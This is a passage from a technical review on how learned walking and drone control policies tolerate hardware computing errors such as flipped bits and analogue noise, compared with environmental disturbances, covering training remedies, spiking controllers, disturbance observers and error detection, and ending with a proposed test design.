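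It could do so because the LSTM generates the stepping rhythm itself. Its memory runs through a repeating cycle, and each state leads to the next without needing feedback from the legs. In simulation, the network stepped at 5.3 cycles per second. On the robot, where it updated half as often, it stepped at 2.8. Both work out to about nine network updates per cycle, as expected if the network, rather than the legs, sets the stepping rate.

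The feedforward policy depended much more on its current inputs than the LSTM did. When the researchers delayed the joint readings by a further 320 milliseconds, the feedforward policy's thigh commands shrank to about a third of the size of the LSTM's, which kept their rhythm. The researchers ran this test on recorded inputs, so it shows how the networks' commands changed but not which robot would have fallen.

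A robot can therefore walk well with little corrective feedback. If the ground is level and nobody pushes it, it can walk by repeating a suitable sequence of movements while its motors hold each joint near its target. The real robot's movements were more repetitive than the simulated ones. A single sine wave accounted for 77 percent of the variation in its joint movements, compared with 40 percent in simulation. In simulation, the policy also made small corrections to foot placement and responded to contact. The real robot still walked, although those corrections largely disappeared.

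The gait correlation, like watching the robot walk, does not show whether the policy recovers from a disturbance. It measures how well the robot keeps its usual rhythm, so a policy that ignored its joint sensors altogether could score well. If a wrong activation shifted one leg's movements slightly, the robot might keep walking only because the shift was harmless.

One failure during development resembled an internal error. The researchers first tried a second LSTM to predict the motors' response. It was more accurate over a single step, but its errors persisted in its memory and corrupted the policy's inputs. The policy then issued worse commands, which made the next predictions worse, and there was no joint sensor to break the cycle. A predictor without memory worked better, with an average error of 0.028 radians over a longer run, compared with 0.070 for the LSTM. These were modelling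 errors on a computer that worked correctly, but an error from a flipped bit in the predictor's memory could spread in the same way.

### Damaged motors and sound computation

*Reinforcement Learning for Robust Parameterized Locomotion Control of Bipedal Robots* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports an accidental test of a learned walking policy on the two-legged robot Cassie. During the experiments, a malfunction weakened two motors in the robot's right leg, one at the hip and one at the knee. The factory controller and another model-based controller could no longer make the robot walk reliably. With the learned policy, it walked on the first attempt, without further tuning.

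Li and colleagues credit the randomized physics in training, especially the joint damping, which varied between 75 and 115 percent of its normal value. This is plausible because a joint with extra damping also moves less than commanded. The policy also received data from the four previous control steps, so it had some information about how the joints were responding. But the researchers did not run the damaged robot with a policy trained without varied damping, so their explanation is unconfirmed.

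Ordinary policies typically do not repeat Cassie's success when the damage is more serious. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) weakened or disabled between one and eight joints of a simulated Cassie. On flat ground, a policy trained only with healthy joints earned an average return of 14.9. Training with weakened joints raised this to 16.9. Adding a network that estimates the condition of each joint from the last ten steps raised it to 52.1.

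Kyon's policy also relies on recent observations. When Gravina and colleagues varied how many past observations it received, most of the improvement came from adding just one. Two successive observations are enough to compare a command with the movement that followed.

*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that explicitly identifies which legs have failed, using one network, and then switches to a policy trained for that case. A real Unitree Go2 crossed rocky ground with one hind leg switched off, and dragged itself across flat ground with both hind legs off.

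These policies succeed by noticing that a joint isn't doing what they told it to do. That may not help when the error is in the policy itself. Zhang and colleagues simulate a half-strength joint by multiplying the policy's output for that joint by 0.5. Halving the corresponding weights and offset in the network's last layer would send the same wrong command to the robot. But the evidence available to the estimator would be different:

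| | Command the network records | Command the joint carries out | Mismatch to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak joint | 1.0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Corrupted output weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |

With corrupted weights, the joint still executes its commands perfectly and appears healthy, so the policy receives no obvious signal to compensate. An error that enters after the software has recorded the command, for instance in an output register, would look like a weak joint, and a policy trained for joint failures might handle it. The failed knee on the real Kyon was a fault of this kind, because the experimenters used software to scale down the torque after the policy had computed its command.

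### How much a few demonstrations can establish

Physical tests of walking robots are expensive and risky, so there are usually few of them. Cassie had one accidental malfunction, and the Go2 made one outing with two kinds of leg failure. A policy that succeeded half the time would pass two such tests a quarter of the time. These runs show that the behaviour is possible, but there are too few of them to usefully estimate how often it fails.

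The chip studies have far more data points, but each covers only one level of hardware error, that of its own device. They therefore don't show how close the policy was to failing. For instance, testing the dancing G1 humanoids only at a weight noise of 0.05 would not have revealed that their success rate drops steeply by the time the noise reaches 0.10.

Results are even harder to extend when only part of a network runs on analogue hardware. In *Neuromorphic Navigation in Static and Dynamic Environments with Dual-Timescale Neuron-Astrocyte Memory*, Tsybina, Antonova and colleagues (2026) also put only part of their network on an analogue chip. Their network navigates simulated mazes and learns without rewards. When most of a network runs on reliable digital hardware, we cannot infer from its success how it would perform if every layer were imprecise.

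A more informative experiment would put the device in the loop, freeze the policy's weights, and run the policy on both the device and an exact digital copy from the same starting states, with and without pushes. The experimenters could then record the device's errors and add them to the digital copy in two runs, one with live sensor readings and one with readings replayed from an error-free run. If the commands strayed much further with the replayed readings, feedback was reducing the effect of the errors. If they strayed equally little in both runs, the network was insensitive to those errors.

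## Experiments on restoring disturbance rejection

If feedback alone does not protect a policy from its own computing errors, engineers can train the policy with errors present, use a controller whose parts correct one another, add a classical feedback loop around the policy, or detect and repair errors. Researchers have tested parts of each approach, but none of the experiments below measured how well a walking robot tolerates computing errors.

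| Remedy | Internal errors in the tests | Main cost | Errors it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with errors | Flipped bits, noisy activations | Extra training, sometimes on each chip | Errors unlike those in training |
| Error-driven spiking network | Voltage noise, altered connections, silenced neurons, delays | An accurate linear model of the plant | Wrong connections from the sensors |
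| Classical loop around the policy | None | A model of the robot | Wrong commands that the added loop treats as intended |
| Detection and redundancy | Flipped bits in image classifiers | From 0.3 percent more parameters to three full copies | Errors that look normal or affect every copy |

### Training with flipped bits

*BERRY* trains a small drone to reach a destination without hitting obstacles while its processor runs at a voltage low enough to flip bits in memory. The policy is a Q-learning network that chooses among 25 possible movements. Training repeats four steps:

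1. The drone makes a movement, usually the one with the highest estimated reward, and the program stores what happened.
2. The program draws a batch of stored experiences. For each one, it computes a target from the reward received and the best estimate for the next state, then calculates how the weights should change to bring the network's estimate closer to that target.
3. The program rounds the weights to 8 bits, flips random bits at a chosen rate, and repeats the calculation with the corrupted network. The targets come from an older copy of the network, which gets flipped bits too.
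4. It adds the two changes together and applies them to the intact weights.

In symbols, the update is

θ ← θ − α(Δ + Δ̃)

where θ stands for the weights, α for the size of the training step, and Δ and Δ̃ for the gradients computed with intact and corrupted weights. Including Δ keeps the policy good on hardware that makes no errors.

The researchers flew simulated drones with 500 different patterns of flipped bits per condition.

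| Bits flipped | Success, ordinary training | Success, trained with flipped bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 1% | 33.0% | 74.8% |

The training did not reduce success when there were no bit errors, and it more than doubled success when one bit in a hundred was wrong. The energy it saved depended on the voltage. Below, V_min is the lowest voltage at which the memory made no errors.

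| Voltage | Bits flipped | Success | Reduction in processor energy | Energy per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 V | None | 88.4% | (baseline) | 53.2 J |
| 0.77 V_min | 0.025% | 88.4% | 3.43-fold | 44.9 J |
| 0.73 V_min | 0.5% | 79.0% | 3.84-fold | 53.0 J |
| 0.64 V_min | 20% | 50.4% | 4.93-fold | 67.8 J |

The rotors use about 95 percent of a flight's energy, so most of the saving is indirect. A cooler processor needs a smaller heatsink, which makes the drone lighter and lets it fly faster. Below 0.77 V_min, wrong decisions cause detours, which cancel the whole saving by 0.73 V_min. Part of the saving doesn't depend on tolerating errors, because the drone could run at V_min without any flipped bits. Compared with flying at V_min, the best setting saves 11 percent of flight energy, not 16.

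Low-voltage errors are persistent faults, because each chip has its own weak memory cells and the same cells give wrong bits at every read at a given voltage. *BERRY* can therefore continue training the policy on the chip that will fly the drone. On a larger simulated drone at 0.70 V_min, the policy trained with random flips succeeded 63.8 percent of the time. After 6,000 training steps with the chip's errors, it succeeded 84.8 percent of the time, nearly the same as at 1 V.

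That extra training used 2,711 joules. It saves about 40 joules per flight compared with running at 1 V, so the savings exceed the energy used in training after roughly 70 flights. But the policy trained with random flips already flies well at 0.77 V_min, and compared with using that policy, the extra training takes about 260 flights to save as much energy as it used. The result may also work well on only one chip at one voltage.

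The training seems to work by lowering internal sensitivity, which reward alone does not constrain. In the version with simulated flips, the drone chooses its movements in step 1 with intact weights, so during training it never has to recover from a mistake caused by a flipped bit. It can, however, learn weights whose outputs change little when bits flip.

The tests covered several obstacle densities, two drones and bit-error patterns measured on two real chips, but not wind or noisy sensors. The lowest practical voltage was 0.76 V_min among sparse obstacles and 0.80 V_min among dense ones, which is one hint that internal and environmental difficulty add up.

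### Dropped activations and changing noise

Campanaro, De Martini and colleagues (2023) did the reverse in *Roll-Drop* for a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. They introduced errors while the simulated robot was walking and left them out when calculating the weight changes. At each control step, every activation in the second hidden layer had a 0.0001 chance of being set to zero. With 256 activations and 50 steps per second, about one activation was dropped every 0.8 seconds. Training failed to settle when the chance was 2.5 times higher.

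The dropped activations were meant to prepare the robot for noisy sensors. In the test, random noise changed each sensor reading by up to 25 percent of its value, and the robot had to walk at least a metre over mildly rough ground. The policy trained with dropped activations succeeded 80 percent of the time, while policies trained in other ways, including one trained with random forces, succeeded less than 40 percent. All the policies used the same random seed, so luck in training may explain part of the gap.

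This is evidence, like the rounding experiments of Kresse and Lampert, that a small internal error during training can help against an environmental disturbance. It doesn't show how well the robot would tolerate wrong activations in use. Setting an activation to zero for one step is also mild compared with a flipped exponent bit or a weight that stays wrong.

The two methods should teach different things. Campanaro and colleagues expose the robot to the consequences of its errors, so it can learn to recover from them, while *BERRY* makes the errors smaller. Using both therefore seems sensible, although the policy became less robust when Campanaro and colleagues also dropped activations during the weight updates. Their dropout rate was ten times higher for the updates, so using both with a lower rate might still work.

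Ordinary noisy training adds noise of one fixed strength to the activations, so it is poorly suited to analogue chips, whose noise varies. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* instead draws the strength at random from a normal distribution centred near the value measured on the chip. The paper tests both methods on image classifiers across a thirtyfold range of noise strengths and compares them with an ideal set of networks, each trained for the exact noise it would face. On a standard set of small images, ordinary noisy training reached 72.3 percent of the ideal score and the new method reached 97.3 percent. On a harder set, the figures were 38.5 and 89.9 percent.

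Training with noise takes no longer than ordinary training, and it helped more than two more general remedies, rounding to 4 bits and searching for flat optima. But the noise in these tests was new at every computation, so the results provide little evidence about weights whose errors stay constant. The tests also used an image classifier, which has no feedback loop in which errors can build up or fade.

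### Protection that disappears in closed loop

*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* explains why its robot-arm policies could look robust in one-output tests but not in closed loop. They learned from human demonstrations with noisy readings of an object's position. The demonstrators steered toward the object, so the arm's own posture was a clue to where the object was. The policies learned to combine this clue with the noisy reading, giving the reading a weight of

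α = *V*/(*V* + *s*²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the training noise and *V* is the error variance of the policy's posture-based guess. For one type of policy on a pick-and-place task, the guess was off by about 7 millimetres and the training noise was 12 millimetres, which makes α about 0.25. A 10-millimetre error in a single reading should therefore shift the policy's estimate of the object's position by only about 2.5 millimetres.

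But in use the policy moves the arm itself. If every reading is off by 10 millimetres, the arm moves towards the wrong place, and its new posture is then consistent with the wrong reading. Until the gripper touches something, the policy's inputs are exactly what they would be if the object had really moved.

Of the 15 policies that qualified for the comparison, eight followed such an offset almost completely and seven partly. Training with noise also lowered success on the pick-and-place task when readings were perfect, from 100 percent without training noise to 65 percent with 12 millimetres and 22 percent with 24 millimetres.

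On one task, training with noise did help a simpler type of network, which handled rapidly changing noise 17 to 30 percentage points better than the same type trained without it. The study also covers sensor errors in simulation, and a reinforcement-learning policy trains on states that it produced itself, so it is less likely to rely on this particular clue. Still, the study gives reason for caution about remedies for internal errors, because a policy that learns to ignore fresh noise may not resist a constant error. The *BERRY* drones, however, did fly in closed loop with persistent bit flips.

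### Neurons that fire to reduce an error

Two recent controllers use spiking neurons that fire only when a spike should bring the plant closer to its target. Their connections were derived from equations rather than learned through reward-based training.

Agliati, Urbano and colleagues (2025), in *SPIKING NEURONS AS PREDICTIVE CONTROLLERS OF LINEAR SYSTEMS*, treat each spike as a small kick *b* to the plant. A neuron fires if the plant's predicted distance from the target is smaller with the kick than without it:

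‖*A*(*x* + *b*) − *z*‖² + μ < ‖*Ax* − *z*‖²

The state of the plant is *x*, the target is *z*, and μ is a small cost for each spike. The matrix *A* predicts the state a short time ahead. Expanding the squares and rearranging gives

(*Ab*)ᵀ(*z* − *Ax*) > (‖*Ab*‖² + μ)/2

The left side is the neuron's voltage, which grows as the plant strays in a direction that the neuron's kick would correct. The right side is the neuron's threshold. The full version adds a penalty for recent activity. Controlling a physical object requires looking ahead, because a kick changes the object's speed immediately but its position only later. In an experiment that counted only a kick's immediate effect, no neuron ever reached its threshold, so the network stayed silent.

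This rule makes single errors easy to correct. A spike fired by mistake moves the plant by one kick, and this change in state brings the neurons that can undo it closer to their thresholds. If a neuron fails to fire, the error grows until another neuron with a similar kick fires. This requires a second such neuron, and the smallest version has only one for each direction, so losing either would remove all correction in that direction. Agliati and colleagues added voltage noise to a network of four neurons controlling a mass on a spring, and the network kept tracking the target.

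*Efficient and robust control with spikes that constrain free energy* applies the same idea to a larger population of neurons that keeps an internal estimate of the plant's state. The neurons fire to reduce a weighted sum of two errors: the difference between the estimate and the sensor readings, and the difference between the estimate and the target. The command to the plant is calculated from the estimate. The drone test described earlier added its faults one on top of another during a 30-second run:

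| Added at | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Variance of the voltage noise raised tenfold | Slightly more spikes, little change in tracking |
| 12 s | Some connections varied by up to 10 percent | Negligible |
| 18 s | A quarter of the neurons silenced | Worse tracking; the remaining neurons fired more |
| 24 s | Delay between neurons raised from 1 to 5 milliseconds | Moderately worse tracking |

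In a separate run, the same type of controller also recovered from random kicks to the drones and coped with much noisier sensors and motion. This is the clearest case here of one type of controller withstanding both kinds of disturbance, but no run combined them. The study also didn't test its other spiking controllers with the same faults, so we can't tell how much of the tolerance is due to the firing rule.

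The connection test was easier than it sounds. The random changes were redrawn at every time step, so they tended to average out, whereas a corrupted stored weight stays wrong. Silencing neurons, by contrast, was a persistent fault. The random changes also affected only the connections that carry spikes between neurons. The connections that bring in sensor readings stayed exact, and loop theory predicts that feedback corrects errors there the least.

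These networks need little computation. With 100 neurons, the controller used 642 spikes, compared with 11,608 for a general-purpose spiking network, and it tracked at least as well. The greater obstacle for walking robots is that both designs need a linear model of the plant, and the dynamics of a leg that repeatedly strikes the ground and lifts off are far from linear.

### Policies that react only to surprises

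*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a neural network with a conventional controller that already stabilizes the plant. An observer predicts each sensor reading. The network receives the difference between the actual and predicted readings, which the researchers call a surprise, and adds a correction to the conventional controller's command.

The observer also receives the complete command, including the network's correction. If the plant is linear and the observer's model of it is exact, the observer predicts the correction's full effect, so the correction produces no prediction error and never returns to the network's input. The network is then outside any loop that could amplify its errors. If a fault reverses the sign of the network's response, the plant will perform worse, but the whole system will remain stable as long as the network is stable by itself.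 With an ordinary policy, the same fault could make the loop unstable.

Barbara and colleagues add to a conventional controller a type of recurrent network that is stable for any values of its training parameters. They tested it on a simulated cart balancing a pole whose mass ranged from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms, with noise in the motion and the sensors. It remained stable over runs much longer than those in training. An ordinary recurrent network added to the same controller often became unstable.

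These tests did not include computing errors, and the stability guarantee covers only some of them. A formula converts the training parameters into the weights that the network uses. If a bit flips in a training parameter and the computer then recalculates the weights, the resulting network is still stable. But a robot would probably store only the finished weights, and a flip in one of those can break the conditions for stability. The guarantee also does not cover errors in the observer or the conventional controller. When the plant differs from its model, stability also requires the network's response to stay below a certain strength, and a corrupted weight could push it above that limit. For nonlinear plants whose state the sensors measure only partly, the guarantee is weaker even on perfect hardware.

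### Disturbance observers on legged robots

A *disturbance observer* uses a model of the robot to calculate how the joints should move under the torque the motors apply. It attributes any difference to an outside torque. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, added one to a learned policy for the four-legged Lite3 robot. If the true disturbance is τ_d, the estimate τ̂_d follows

dτ̂_d/d*t* = *L*(τ_d − τ̂_d)

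With the chosen value of *L* = 1 per second, the estimate reaches 63 percent of a constant disturbance after one second and 95 percent after three. The controller subtracts the estimate from the motor torque and also gives the estimate to the policy as an input.

Across eleven simulated conditions with extra loads, shifted weight or weakened motors, this reduced speed errors by 57 percent compared with an ordinary learned policy and by 18 percent compared with a stronger method. The real robot carried 11.5 kilograms, almost its own weight, after training with loads of at most 3 kilograms.

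Like the policies trained for joint failures, the observer can detect a weak motor but not a wrong command from the policy. If a corrupted weight makes the policy command 5 newton-metres too much at the knee, the observer includes the extra torque in its calculation, and the knee moves as predicted. The observer therefore estimates zero disturbance and corrects nothing.

An observer also adds values that faults can corrupt. If a flipped bit adds 10 newton-metres to the stored estimate, the controller immediately applies 10 newton-metres of erroneous torque. According to the equation, this error decays to 3.7 newton-metres after one second. A constant fault in the estimate's update causes an error that never fades.

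For the humanoid G1, *ADAPT* gives the observer's estimate only to the policy and does not use it to adjust the motor torque directly. The paper's closest test to an internal fault involved injecting known torques at the shoulders, elbow and waist while the robot walked. To the observer, this resembles an error that enters after the software has recorded the command, for instance in an output register. The observer identified the torques accurately in simulation and less accurately on the real robot. The policy did not receive the estimates during this test, so the test measured detection but not recovery.

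A loop that compares the robot's behaviour with its goal has a better chance of catching a wrong command. For example, an integrator could compare measured with commanded walking speed and adjust the speed request that the policy receives. If a corrupted weight made the robot walk too slowly, the request would rise until the speed was right, provided the damaged policy still walked faster when the request rose. This correction would be too slow to prevent most falls, but it could remove a lasting drift.

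The added loop would need reliable hardware. If a fault shifts the loop's calculation of the speed error, it will hold the robot at the wrong speed. Black solved the same problem by building his feedback network from stable passive parts. A speed loop stores only a few numbers, so engineers could duplicate them or run the loop on a separate, hardened processor at little cost.

### Detecting errors and voting

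Range limits worked in engine controllers and in CREATE's circuits. This form of detection requires the fewest resources, but it misses wrong values within the normal range.

Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, try to catch such errors with a second, much smaller neural network that reads the scores an image classifier gives to each possible label. In an intact classifier, these scores follow patterns. For example, a handwritten 5 usually also scores fairly high as a 3 or an 8. A flipped bit tends to break these patterns. The researchers trained the small network on scores from intact classifiers and from classifiers with one flipped bit, and tested it with five classifiers.

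The detector increased the number of parameters by only 0.3 to 1.1 percent and needed no change to the classifier. It missed 5 to 9 percent of the wrong answers caused by flipped bits and raised false alarms for 3 to 12 percent of the right answers. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm by reloading the weights and recomputing the answer.

At those rates, a policy that runs 50 times a second would set off between one and six false alarms every second. Real faults are rare, so almost all alarms would be false. Waiting for several alarms in a row would help, but neighbouring control steps have similar inputs and may trigger the same mistake. A walking policy also has no labels to score, so its detector would have to learn which joint commands normally go with which sensor readings. After a push, both the commands and the readings may look unusual even though the network is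 healthy, so a good test of the detector would include pushes.

With redundancy, designers don't have to define what looks normal. They run three copies of a computation and take a majority vote, which overrules a single wrong copy. Triplication adds more than twice the original hardware, so some designers triplicate only the most sensitive layers. Finding these layers takes a large fault-injection study, and adding the protection requires another.

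Repeating a computation helps only if the copies' errors are independent. Running the same network twice can reveal a one-off arithmetic error but not a corrupted weight, because both runs use that weight and produce the same wrong answer. *BERRY* therefore rejects repeated computation as a remedy for errors in low-voltage memory. Ordinary error-correcting codes can also fail in such memory, because one stored word may contain several wrong bits. According to Cano-Páez and colleagues, checksums built into the matrix multiplications protect the operations but not necessarily the stored parameters.

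Walking policies are small, which makes storage protection more attractive for them than for large models. A G1 policy with 40,000 weights needs 160 kilobytes in 32-bit format, so three copies fit in less than half a megabyte. Another option, which uses less memory, is to keep a checksum of the stored weights and one clean copy in protected memory to reload when the checksum fails. This would catch a single flipped weight bit even if it didn't change the robot's behaviour. It would not detect wrong activations, and the robot would have to stay upright until the weights were reloaded.

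### A test that crosses both kinds of disturbance

An experiment that settled the question would apply the same internal and environmental disturbances, separately and together, to many controllers for one robot. These should include classical controllers and learned policies trained with and without strong pushes. All should use the same joint controller, sensors, update rate and number format. Engineers would adjust each one until its speed error and number of falls on undisturbed ground were about equal to the others', because a controller might otherwise seem to tolerate internal disturbances only because it walks better to begin with.

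Each controller would then face every combination in this grid:

| | No environmental disturbance | Push | Low friction | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No internal fault** | Baseline | Environmental only | Environmental only | Environmental only |
| **Transient fault** | Internal only | Both | Both | Both |
| **Persistent fault** | Internal only | Both | Both | Both |

The internal faults should include flipped bits in the weights, wrong activations, corrupted controller state and wrong outputs, and the results for each type should be reported separately. A transient fault would last one control step, and a persistent one would last until the end of the run, except in extra runs where the program reloads the weights after a set delay. Faults and pushes should occur at random points in the stride, because a robot's ability to recover can change greatly within a fifth of a second.

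Researchers should compare learned and classical controllers at equal bit error rates, to find which is safer on a given chip, and at equal numbers of flipped bits, to find which is more sensitive to each error. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵, a network with 40,000 8-bit weights has about three flipped bits per run, while a classical controller with 100 8-bit numbers has one flipped bit in about 125 runs. Researchers should also search for the most harmful single flip, since random tests can miss a few critical weights.

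The combined runs would reveal damage that the separate ones hide. Let *s*₀ be the share of undisturbed runs that succeed, and *s*_I and *s*_E the shares with only an internal or only an environmental disturbance. If the two did not affect each other, the share with both would be about

*s*_I*s*_E/*s*₀

Suppose a robot always succeeds when undisturbed, 98 percent of the time with a fault alone, and 80 percent of the time with a push alone. With both, it should succeed about 78 percent of the time. If it succeeds only 30 percent of the time, the fault has removed much of its ability to reject pushes while barely affecting its ordinary walking. The frozen roll-rate signal in ANYmal had a similar effect.

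Finally, the researchers would compare the controllers' rankings under the two kinds of disturbance. A rank correlation is unlikely to be due to chance if it reaches about 0.65 with ten controllers, or about 0.45 with twenty. Each controller should come from its own training run or design, because copies of one policy would add no information. Around 2,000 runs per condition would measure a success rate near 80 percent to within about two percentage points. That many runs is practical now that simulators run thousands of robots in parallel.

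The learned policies should also be ranked separately from the classical controllers. If the two groups differ greatly, the overall correlation could be strong even when a push test doesn't help choose among the learned policies. Versions of these policies trained with flipped bits or protected by checksums could then be tested on the same grid, to show whether a remedy restores the robot's response to pushes or only its ordinary walk.
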